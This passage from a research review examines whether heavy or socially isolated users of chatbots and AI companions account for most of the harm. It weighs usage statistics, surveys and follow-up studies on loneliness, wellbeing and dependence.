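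The Claude categories overlap as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows that most conversations in every affective category except sexual role-play also counted as personal advice. Anthropic also noticed that long counseling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship. A count based on why people opened the chat would miss these shifts, which are most likely to matter for people who talk at length.

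More recent figures are higher. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, one for each user. Users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of these, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all those kept. Health and careers were each more than twice as common.

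In November 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with it. Faisal (2026) summarizes the report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Users ask for life advice in roughly 15% of their conversations with ChatGPT, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems.

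| Chatbot | Date | What researchers counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2025 study | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT | 2025 study | Messages | Expressing | 11% |
| Claude | April 2025 | Conversations | Affective | 2.9% |
| Claude | April 2025 | Conversations | Companionship and role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Claude | March–April 2026 | Conversations, one per user | Personal guidance | About 6% |
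| ChatGPT | Reported November 2026 | Conversations | Life advice | About 15% |

Personal use of ChatGPT may well have increased, but the eightfold difference between the first and last rows isn't a reliable measure of that growth because the studies categorized messages differently. The 2025 study had a separate category for practical guidance, which made up about 28% of messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A question about whether to accept a job might have gone there in 2025 and counted as life advice in 2026.

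Whether a study counts messages, conversations or people matters particularly for heavy users. A person who sends 200 messages in one long conversation counts 200 times in a study of messages and once in a study of conversations. Someone who has 50 conversations in a week is more likely to enter a random sample of conversations, but counts only once if researchers keep one conversation per user. This rule removed about 361,000 conversations from Anthropic's 2026 sample, all from people who appeared more than once. Those people probably include most of the heavy users.

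These shares don't measure how many people use a chatbot for personal matters. If 1.9% of messages are personal, they could come from 1.9% of users who discuss nothing else, or from every user once in about 50 messages. Anthropic did not analyze individual users in its 2025 study, but it did check that a few very active people were not driving the results. It found an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category of the sample. As Anthropic points out, this does not rule out such people, because a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find them.

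Personal use can also be heavy without replacing human contact. Faisal describes a hedge-fund worker in the New York Times report who has spent months using ChatGPT and Claude to manage much of his dating life. He asks them to improve his dating profile and interpret messages from his dates. He would probably rank high on any measure of personal use, but he uses the chatbots to meet people.

### Time spent on companion apps

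About 20 million people used Character.AI each month in late 2024. Lee and Joseph (2025) report in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* that the average user spent more than an hour a day there in October 2024. More than half of users were 24 or younger. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, so its current users may behave differently.

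An average of an hour a day could describe very different groups of people. Everyone might use the app for about an hour, or one user in ten might use it for six hours and everyone else for half an hour. In the second case, the average is still just over an hour, but the top tenth account for 57% of all the time spent. The average also depends on whether it includes people who did not open the app that day.

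Between July 2024 and January 2025, Lee and Joseph collected data on about three million Character.AI characters, which are chatbots that users create for other people to talk to. Just 1.6% of the characters, or roughly 48,000, drew more than 80% of all interactions. The typical character had only 373 interactions, while the most popular, a video-game villain called Scaramouche, had 457 million. These figures don't show that a small share of users did most of the chatting, because interactions would be just as concentrated if every user spent the same amount of time on the site and most of them chose the same popular characters.

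### The missing figure

A test of whether heavy users account for a large share of the harm would start with their share of total use and their share of the conversations that show signs of harm. Neither OpenAI's October 2025 estimates nor Anthropic's 2025 study gives these figures. Phang and colleagues write that a small number of users are responsible for a disproportionate share of emotional use, but they do not quantify that share for ChatGPT as a whole. Nor can it be calculated from their results, because their power users came from the very top of the ranking for voice messages.

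The companies probably have most of the data needed to show whether signs of harm are concentrated among heavy users. They could rank users by time spent over a month, divide them into tenths, and publish each tenth's share of total time and of conversations that show signs of attachment or suicidal intent. These figures would not measure isolation or prove that use caused harm.

Outside researchers have begun to get some access. In February 2026, Anthropic started a pilot with several groups, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of the researchers' questions about each one. To study heavy users this way, researchers would also need to know which conversations came from the same person.

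### Why definitions of heavy use go out of date

Any such ranking would need a date, because people are using chatbots more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked a sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after joining, they were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If a researcher defined heavy use as 40 messages a day, a new user who sent 30 would be below the threshold but would pass it within six months by following the average trend.

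Part of the growth comes from work. A Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees in February 2026 found that 50% used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, and a record 13% used it every day (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). In *Who's in Charge?*, software development and other technical subjects made up about 40% of Claude conversations and carried very little of the risk the study examined. As AI spreads at work, total message counts will become a poorer guide to that risk.

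Defining heavy users by rank avoids the problem of rising averages, but it selects a more extreme group as the service grows. The top 1,000 users are 0.01% of a service with 10 million users and 0.002% of one with 50 million. A percentage, such as the top 1% by time in a given month, would be more stable. Counting only personal conversations would exclude people who use chatbots all day for work.

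## What one-time surveys find about heavy use, isolation and wellbeing

Surveys can measure how many people chatbot users confide in, which platform records don't show. Zhang and colleagues' survey of 1,131 American Character.AI users comes closest to testing the claim about heavy, isolated users. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The preprint reports that 244 people donated their chats and the published version reports 237, so their coefficients may differ slightly.

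Participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. Their wellbeing score was their average answer, from 1 to 7, to six statements about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. Three of the six concern social connection, so people with few confidants will tend to score lower partly because the scale itself measures connection.

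### Intensity and companionship use

In the preprint, users with higher interaction intensity reported higher wellbeing. Each additional unit on the intensity score, roughly a standard deviation, was associated with a wellbeing score 0.26 points higher. People who chose companionship as their main purpose scored 0.47 points lower on wellbeing than people with other purposes and the same intensity, which was also the gap between single people and people with partners.

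Companionship use went with lower wellbeing on all three of the researchers' measures, but the measures disagree about whether intensity makes a difference.

| Measure of companionship use | Difference in wellbeing | Change in that difference per unit of intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from a list | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Person's own description of the chatbot | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Share of donated chat sessions | −0.27 | −0.13 |

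Only the first figure in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Among people with other purposes, each additional unit of intensity went with 0.29 points more wellbeing. Among companionship users, the slope is 0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01, so intense users had about the same wellbeing as light ones. The gap between companionship users and other users grows from 0.10 points at one unit below average intensity to 0.70 at one unit above, but only because the other users' scores rise. These coefficients don't support the preprint's heading for the result, "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being", or suggest that companionship users would feel better if they cut back.

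The pattern is clearer for self-disclosure. Zhang and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt telling a chatbot personal things. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, each additional unit of comfort was associated with wellbeing about 0.31 points lower, while among other users there was no clear link. Low wellbeing may well have come first, because people in distress have more of it to talk about. Of the conversations with highly personal disclosures, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

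### Few confidants and intense use

Users with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main purpose. Overall, 11.8% of users chose it, and the proportion was about three percentage points higher for each unit lower on the network score. Users with fewer confidants also felt more comfortable disclosing personal things, but they did not use chatbots more intensely. If that holds elsewhere, heavy users are isolated about as often as anyone else, and few people will be both isolated and heavy users.

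The regressions in Zhang and colleagues' preprint don't support its abstract's claim that companionship use goes with lower wellbeing particularly among people who lack strong human support. The researchers tested whether network size changed the link between companionship use and wellbeing, once for each measure of companionship use, and got coefficients of 0.07, 0.01 and −0.02, none distinguishable from zero. The first test included only about 133 people who chose companionship as their main purpose, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The second is better evidence because about half of the sample described their chatbot in companionship terms. In that test, the link was much the same whether people had many confidants or few.

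Stanford HAI's news article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) made a still stronger claim. It reported that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was their main purpose. The preprint contains no test of how intensity, network size and purpose combine, and its sample is too small for one. If a quarter of the 133 companionship users were in the top quarter for intensity, and a quarter of those were in the bottom quarter for number of confidants, there would be about eight people to study.

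People with few confidants tend to report lower wellbeing, and so do people who use AI for companionship. People in both groups therefore probably have low scores even if the combination adds no further risk, which may be how the stronger claim arose.

The preprint tests intensity together with network size, and the result counts against the idea of a distinct risk group. The coefficients are 0.24 for intensity, 0.51 for network size and −0.11 for their interaction. For people one unit above or below average on each score, these coefficients predict the following differences in wellbeing from the average user.

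| | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Few confidants | −0.86 | −0.16 |
| Many confidants | +0.38 | +0.64 |

People with few confidants who use chatbots lightly have the lowest wellbeing. Intense users with few confidants score higher on wellbeing than the separate associations for intensity and isolation predict. They would score lower than predicted if the combination did extra damage.

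Zhang and colleagues interpret the same interaction to mean that network size matters less for the wellbeing of intense users, and they worry that heavy chatbot use undermines what people gain from their friends. That is possible, but according to their coefficients, people with many confidants still score higher on wellbeing when they use chatbots intensely.

These results don't apply directly to hours of use, because the intensity score partly measures whether people are proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Someone who answers every question cheerfully will score high on both intensity and wellbeing. The researchers got the same results when they split the score into behavior and attitudes, but one of the two behavior items is the number of chatbots the person can talk to about private matters. The other is daily time, where the average answer fell between the bands for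 10–30 and 31–60 minutes, so many "intense" users may spend only an hour or two a day with chatbots.

The donated chats are unlikely to fill this gap. A regression in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* shows that people who used the companions more intensively were less likely to donate, although the accompanying text states the opposite. If the regression is right, the donated chats underrepresent heavy users.

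### Session length and loneliness

In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) asked more directly about time. They surveyed 404 adults, nearly all American, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Participants completed an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale and all six Lubben questions.

People who had longer chatbot sessions tended to be slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, so session length accounts for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used a chatbot was not clearly linked to loneliness. The researchers then built a regression that explained about half of the variation in loneliness, and expressed each coefficient in standard deviations.

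| Factor | Association with loneliness |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) | 0.36 |
| Social network size | −0.32 |
| Problematic chatbot use | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Session length | 0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Personality and human relationships clearly predict loneliness better than time with a chatbot does. But the regression may understate the role of time because it holds problematic use constant. If long sessions lead to problematic use, and problematic use makes people lonelier, holding it constant removes part of the effect of long sessions. Liu and colleagues estimated this indirect effect at only 0.02 standard deviations, so the missing part is probably small for the people they surveyed.

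Most of the 404 respondents were light users. About 78% had sessions of half an hour or less, and only about five people had sessions longer than four hours. A survey like this could easily miss a harm that affects only the heaviest users.

### The case that isolated users gain most

Companionship may be most valuable to people who have little of it. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone watching television doesn't give up time with a friend by talking to a chatbot, so even a poor substitute for company could be an improvement. If so, limiting heavy use by isolated people would restrict those who have the most to lose.

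The best survey evidence for this view comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026). The study covered 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Of these, 168 had used a chatbot for company or emotional support in the previous three months. The other 259 either didn't use chatbots or used them only for practical tasks. Most companionship users talked to Doubao, a general-purpose assistant.

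The users had fewer human contacts than the nonusers, yet they were less lonely. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the difference was about 1.2 points for people with average networks, after adjustment for age, health, income and other circumstances. The difference was larger for people with fewer contacts, as one would expect if chatbots made up for missing company. At a Lubben score of 12, the predicted loneliness score was 6.7 for nonusers and 5.1 for users, compared with 5.3 and 4.7 at a Lubben score of 20.

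Similarly, a large survey of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026), found that companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. This is consistent with the Character.AI result, in which the link between intensity of use and wellbeing was most positive among people with few confidants.

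These findings seem to conflict with the lower wellbeing of companionship users on Character.AI, but the studies compared different groups. Chen and colleagues compared companionship users with people who didn't use chatbots for company. Zhang and colleagues surveyed only chatbot users and compared those who wanted companionship with those who wanted entertainment or help. People who turn to a chatbot for company could be worse off than those who use it for entertainment and still better off than they would be without it. Age may also matter. In Gallup's survey of young people, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier.

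Chatbots may not account for the whole difference in loneliness in Guangzhou. The difference is suspiciously large, exceeding the 0.86 points of extra loneliness associated with losing someone close in the past year. Yet about three-quarters of the users turned to a chatbot for company on fewer than five days a week. If that company relieved loneliness, people who sought it more often should also have been less lonely, but there was no clear link between frequency and loneliness among users.

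Selection could produce much of the pattern. An isolated older person who learns to use a new app may be more energetic or less depressed than one who doesn't. The users in Guangzhou had more education and confidence with smartphones. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not measure mood or how lonely people were before they started. The difference may also be larger among isolated people simply because those with many contacts already have low loneliness scores, which leaves less room for users to score lower.

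Even taken at face value, the survey shows that most companionship users were not isolated. A third scored in the isolated range (below 12 on the Lubben scale), twice the share among nonusers.

### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Among the companionship users in Guangzhou, people who were more emotionally dependent on chatbots were also lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence with four statements, such as feeling unsettled when the usual chatbot is unavailable, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people with similar social networks who used chatbots equally often.

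If the two results are roughly combined, the 1.2-point advantage over nonusers would disappear, for a user with an average network, at a dependence score of about 4.3 out of 5. That is about 1.6 points above the users' average, and few users would score that high. The calculation mixes estimates from separate models, but it suggests that if some of these older adults are badly affected, dependence would identify them better than frequency of use.

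Liu, Shih and colleagues studied dependence in a more committed group, 666 adults recruited through online communities for users of AI companions in China. They measured dependence with six statements about experiences such as failing to cut down and feeling anxious without the chatbot. Lonelier people were somewhat more dependent, with a correlation of 0.19. That link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how human the chatbot seemed and how well it met people's psychological needs, such as feeling accepted.

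They then tested whether the link between having needs met and being dependent was stronger for lonelier people. Across the full sample it was, with a slope of 0.41 compared with 0.23 for the less lonely. However, much of this difference came from 83 people who used miscellaneous platforms. Among the 583 users of five named companion apps, the interaction was smaller, and its confidence interval included both zero and the full-sample value. Liu, Shih and colleagues describe the interaction as absent on those apps, but that is too strong, because it could be as large as in the full sample.

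As with intensity scores, some of the links with dependence may come from overlap between the survey questions. For example, the dependence questions include whether the companion really understands the person, and the questions on how human the chatbot seems include whether it understands subtle meanings.

The survey also recorded how often people used AI companions and how often they saw friends or family, so it could in principle examine people who were both heavy users and isolated. But only 85 participants used a companion every day, and only 77 saw nobody face to face in a typical week. If daily use and isolation were unrelated, about 10 people would be in both groups.

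### Direction, samples and self-reported time

Chatbot users could be lonelier than nonusers in a one-time survey just because lonely people are more likely to start using chatbots. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and 30 of 100 lonely people start using one, compared with 10 of 100 people who aren't lonely. Then 75% of users are lonely, but only 44% of nonusers are. Adjusting for age or income wouldn't remove the difference, because loneliness led people to the chatbot. To learn whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first, researchers have to question the same people again, as a one-year follow-up of Character.AI users did.

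Some participants believe chatbots changed their social lives. When Zhang and colleagues asked about negative effects, one person wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore", and another said they had stopped making friends and become very lonely. Others said chatbots had made them better at awkward social situations. But people can be wrong about causes, and the survey asked everyone for both a good effect and a bad one. It is also unclear who wrote a few of the answers. Asked how chatbots had improved their own life, one participant replied that "Mental health chatbots provide CBT-based strategies and tools", which reads like text from a chatbot.

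All the surveys of chatbot users missed people who had already quit. Zhang and colleagues required more than a month of use, and Liu and colleagues required regular weekly use. If a chatbot helps some lonely people find friends and they then stop using it, the remaining users will be lonelier on average than everyone who ever tried it, and the chatbot will look worse than it is. If people who feel harmed quit instead, it will look better than it is. The companion communities where Liu, Shih and colleagues recruited probably attract people who are unusually attached to their chatbots.

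People also make mistakes when they estimate their daily chatbot time from memory, and random mistakes weaken correlations. If reported time correlates only 0.5 with actual time, a true correlation of 0.20 with loneliness will appear as 0.10, the value that Liu and colleagues found for session length. Estimates of the joint effect of time and isolation weaken more because they depend on two imperfect measures. If reported time and reported isolation each correlate 0.7 with their true values, the estimated interaction between them may shrink by about half.

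Mistakes in self-reported use may not be random. Someone who feels guilty about their chatbot use might overestimate it or hide it. The highest answer option on the Character.AI survey was "more than 3 hours per day", which groups someone who chats for three and a half hours a day with someone who chats for twelve.

### Seven profiles or one continuum

Liu and colleagues also sorted their 404 participants into seven profiles, which may help show whether heavy, isolated users are a distinct group. The table shows how far each profile's average is from that of the whole sample, in standard deviations.

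| Profile | Share | Session length | Frequency of use | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate Users | 23% | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled Dependent Users | 18% | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely Light Users | 15% | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely Moderate Users | 14% | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-Wary Light Users | 12% | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
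| Socially Challenged Frequent Users | 11% | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged Light Users | 8% | −0.60 | −2.20 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

No profile combined long sessions with high loneliness. The Fulfilled Dependent Users had the longest sessions and the most problematic use, but they were less lonely than average, had adequate social connections and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with people. The three lonely profiles, which made up 39% of the sample, had average or short sessions. Despite their names, the Lonely Light Users had longer sessions than the Lonely Moderate Users.

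Liu and colleagues conclude that similar patterns of use can go with very different outcomes. Their main example is the contrast between the Fulfilled Dependent Users and the Lonely Moderate Users, who both score high on problematic use. But the Lonely Moderate Users' sessions were shorter on average by almost one standard deviation, so the two groups' use was not very similar.

It is doubtful that the seven profiles are real types of people. Liu and colleagues used k-means, which sorts similar participants into as many groups as the researcher chooses, even when the data has no natural divisions. They chose seven partly because the resulting profiles were easy to interpret.

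One check is the silhouette score, which compares a person's average distance from members of their own group (a) with their average distance from members of the nearest other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means a person clearly belongs to their profile, and a score near 0 means they are on the border between two profiles. The average was −0.04, so the typical participant was no closer to people with the same profile than to people with a neighboring one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge some overlap and call the profiles exploratory.

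They also report that the profiles differ significantly in loneliness, problematic use and session length, but this is weak support because the algorithm grouped people by characteristics like these, so the groups were bound to differ. A more convincing test would be whether the same seven profiles appear in a new sample, or whether a person's profile predicts their later wellbeing better than their separate scores do.

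Risk can still be concentrated in some users even if users don't fall into natural types. Blood pressure varies continuously, but doctors treat people above a threshold because their risk is higher. The threshold is a practical choice, and people just above and just below it are nearly the same. If a company offered a different version of its chatbot to each of the seven profiles, many users could end up with a different version after giving a slightly different answer on one questionnaire.

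## What follow-up studies find about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and found that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms. That correlation doesn't show which came first, and few researchers have surveyed the same people again to find out. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a recent review, describes the follow-up evidence on adolescents as especially limited.

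### What a second survey adds

Suppose that researchers measure loneliness and chatbot use in the same people in January and again in May. They can then fit two equations, which together make up a cross-lagged panel model:

Loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × use in January

Use in May = c × use in January + d × loneliness in January

The first term in each equation accounts for where people started, since most people who were lonely in January will still be lonely in May. The coefficient b shows whether heavier users became lonelier than lighter users who had been equally lonely in January. The coefficient d shows whether lonely people increased their use more than others who had started at the same level of use. If only d is above zero, that suggests selection; if only b is, that suggests an effect of use. If both are, loneliness and use may each increase the other.

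Loneliness in May can't have caused chatbot use in January, but something else could have caused both. Someone whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in January and be living alone by May. Researchers can adjust for such changes only if they measure them.

Imprecise survey questions can also make selection look like harm. Suppose that people's loneliness never changes, that chatbots have no effect on it, and that lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.3. If half the variation in the survey's loneliness score is random error, the January score only partly captures how lonely each person was. Chatbot use in January provides some of the missing information, so b is about 0.11 standard deviations instead of zero. If only a tenth of the variation is error, b falls to about 0.03.

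### Four surveys over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes and how emotionally isolated they had felt over the previous four months, and they completed a broader measure of social connection (Hedrih, 2026).

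People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On the broader measure of connection, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

The abstract and Hedrih's report give the direction of these links but not their size, so the increase in loneliness could be too small to matter much to the people concerned.

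Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. These events did not predict more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain why use and loneliness rose together. A slower change, such as the onset of depression, could still explain it.

In each survey, only 26–30% of participants reported social use, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The results therefore mostly concern the difference between no social use and some, and provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. Dropout was also considerable. Of the participants, 979 (46%) completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three.

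### Why the two measures disagree

The two measures may reflect different things. Someone can feel emotionally cut off for a few months while still having friends, support and a sense of belonging. If chatbot use affects that feeling before it affects a person's relationships, the single question would show the change first.

The abstract describes the broader measure as more stable. When scores barely move in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict, and a study can easily miss a small effect. A single question picks up short-term changes but also more random error, which can create a false effect, as in the example above. With four surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own usual level instead of with other people, which makes such a false effect less likely.

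The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because two estimates of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. The path from loneliness to chatbot use has better support than the reverse because it appeared on both measures.

### A year on Character.AI

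Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured interaction intensity and wellbeing with the same scales as in their earlier one-time survey.

People who used chatbots more intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later. Each additional standard deviation of initial intensity predicted intensity 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later, companionship use 0.32 higher and self-disclosure 0.28 higher. It also predicted nearly double the odds that a person was still using the chatbots.

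Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different forms of engagement reinforce one another, but part of this result depends on how they measured companionship use. People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on intensity a year later than other users who started at the same intensity. When the researchers instead measured companionship use from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

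More intense use is linked to later companionship use partly because less intense users were more likely to stop using the chatbots, and the main analysis gave the 108 people who stopped a companionship score of zero. Among the 331 who continued, the link was 0.28 on the first measure of companionship and 0.10 on the second, and only the 0.28 is distinguishable from zero.

Intensity of chatbot use at the start had no clear direct link to wellbeing a year later (−0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06), once the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later intensity. They did find an indirect link through later intensity. Intense users tended to remain intense users (0.42 in this model), and people who used chatbots intensely at follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08). Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect link of about −0.03, or roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point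 wellbeing scale. The indirect links for companionship use and self-disclosure were about −0.02.

Only the first step of this calculation compares measurements taken at different times. The second compares intensity of use and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so low wellbeing could have led to more intense use. Adjusting for starting wellbeing accounts for long-standing unhappiness, but not for a bad year that both lowered a person's mood and led them to use a chatbot.

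Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating use between the two surveys as a mixture of the starting and follow-up scores. The link with wellbeing stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as the mixture moved toward the starting score. This would happen if only recent use harmed wellbeing, or if unhappy people had recently started using chatbots more. The simulation can't be used to tell which is true because it adds no information about what people did during the year.

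### Whether chatbots took the place of people

At follow-up, people also reported how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week. More intense users reported less in-person time (−0.17), and people with less in-person time had lower wellbeing (by 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time). The product of these two figures is again about −0.02.

Lower in-person contact accounts for about three-tenths of the link between later intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing, although the abstract says it "mainly explained" the links between chatbot engagement and wellbeing. The total link is about −0.08, of which −0.02 runs through in-person time. The remaining −0.06 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but a real link may still exist. Among people who were still using the chatbots, the remainder was −0.11 and clearly distinguishable from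 zero.

The first survey didn't ask about in-person time, so the study can't show whether anyone's contact fell, let alone whether chatbot use displaced it. A remote worker who lived alone all year and talked to chatbots every evening would fit the reported pattern without having spent any less time with people. An experiment that assigns people to use chatbots can test for an effect more directly, and Fortune (2026) reports that one with more than 12,000 French adults left chatbot users lonelier after four weeks.

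### Who was missing at follow-up

About 63% of the original Character.AI participants did not take the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the platform that recruited them, so the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 478 people who still had active accounts, 439 (92%) answered, so few people can have refused because of how they felt about chatbots.

With other characteristics held equal, the odds of returning for the follow-up were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of initial use intensity and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing. The follow-up therefore underrepresents the most intense users, who matter most for judging whether heavy users are a distinct risk group.

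Zhang and colleagues statistically adjusted their results for each person's estimated chance of returning, using information from the first survey and from people's Prolific accounts. That information would not show whether someone gave up paid surveys in the following months because they had become too absorbed in a chatbot or too depressed.

### Distress and dependence among adolescents

A larger survey found a link in only one direction. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed Chinese adolescents, averaging 13 years old, in the spring and autumn school terms of 2022. Both surveys were completed by 3,843 of them. They measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, then fitted a cross-lagged model like the one above.

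| Earlier measure | Later measure | Link, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not distinguishable from zero) |

By the benchmarks Huang and colleagues use for this kind of model, the first two links are medium-sized and the last two are too weak to count as small. A moderate average effect of dependence on mental health would probably have shown up in a sample this large.

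Students who used AI to escape problems or to avoid being alone were more dependent on it at the second survey (0.115 and 0.107), while those who used it for entertainment or information were not. Depressed students were slightly more likely to start using it for the first two reasons. These results support the view that why people use AI is a better warning sign than how much they use it.

These findings may not apply well to today's chatbots. The first survey took place before ChatGPT was released, and the questionnaire defined AI to include service robots and voice assistants such as Siri as well as chatbots. Probably few of these students had ever had a long personal conversation with the AI they were asked about.

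The study also set a low threshold for dependence. Students rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and an average above 2 counted as dependence. A student who mildly disagreed with four statements and mildly agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The share of students counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the two surveys, but many of them may have had only slight symptoms.

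Two surveys were also too few to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student, so the link of 0.104 doesn't necessarily mean that a student who becomes more depressed will then become more dependent.

### Replika users' posts on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used social media posts instead of questionnaires. They identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything these users had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were users of forums about general chatbots, users of forums about voice assistants, and Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants.

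The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had posted about as often, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress in the first year. They then calculated a difference in differences:

(after − before, for Replika users) − (after − before, for comparison users)

Comparing how each group's posts changed over time removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups and of any change that affected everyone on Reddit equally. Software classified the posts by their language. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that expressed loneliness rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the share that expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

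The increase in loneliness is relative and comes mainly from a fall in the comparison groups. On the paper's measure of average change, lonely language barely changed among Replika users (0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Concluding that Replika made people lonelier therefore requires assuming that its users would otherwise have improved as much as the comparison groups. Suicidal language, however, rose among Replika users themselves, by 0.12 on the same measure.

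Matching could produce a gap like the one for loneliness even if Replika had no effect. To match the Replika users, the comparison users must have posted lonely messages in the first year. Some of them were probably just having a bad year and later recovered. If Replika attracts people whose loneliness lasts longer, fewer of its users would have recovered even without the chatbot.

Another weakness is that the starting date is a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they began using the chatbot. People may also join such a forum because something has gone wrong. In early 2023, for example, Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and Yuan and colleagues note that this caused widespread distress. The comparison groups had no equivalent shock.

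The subject of the posts may also have affected the classifiers' results. People who discuss an AI companion are likely to mention loneliness more often than people who discuss a voice assistant, even if they feel no worse. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers emphasize that the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

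### Whether loneliness and use feed each other

In its article on the earlier Character.AI survey, Stanford HAI warned that AI companionship could create a vicious circle. That would require loneliness to lead to more chatbot use and chatbot use to lead to more loneliness, and only one of the four studies found links in both directions.

| Study | Loneliness or distress predicts later use or dependence | Use or dependence predicts later loneliness or distress |
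|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn, single question | Yes | Yes |
| Folk and Dunn, broader measure | Yes | Not detected |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | No clear direct link |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Not detected |
| Yuan and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, but the date of first use is unknown |

The evidence more consistently supports selection, in which lonely people turn to chatbots, than an effect of chatbot use on loneliness. The case for that effect rests mainly on one survey question and on the Reddit posts, where selection could explain much of the result. It is still plausible that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, a study of students, notes that smartphone addiction and depressive symptoms have predicted each other in studies that surveyed people repeatedly.

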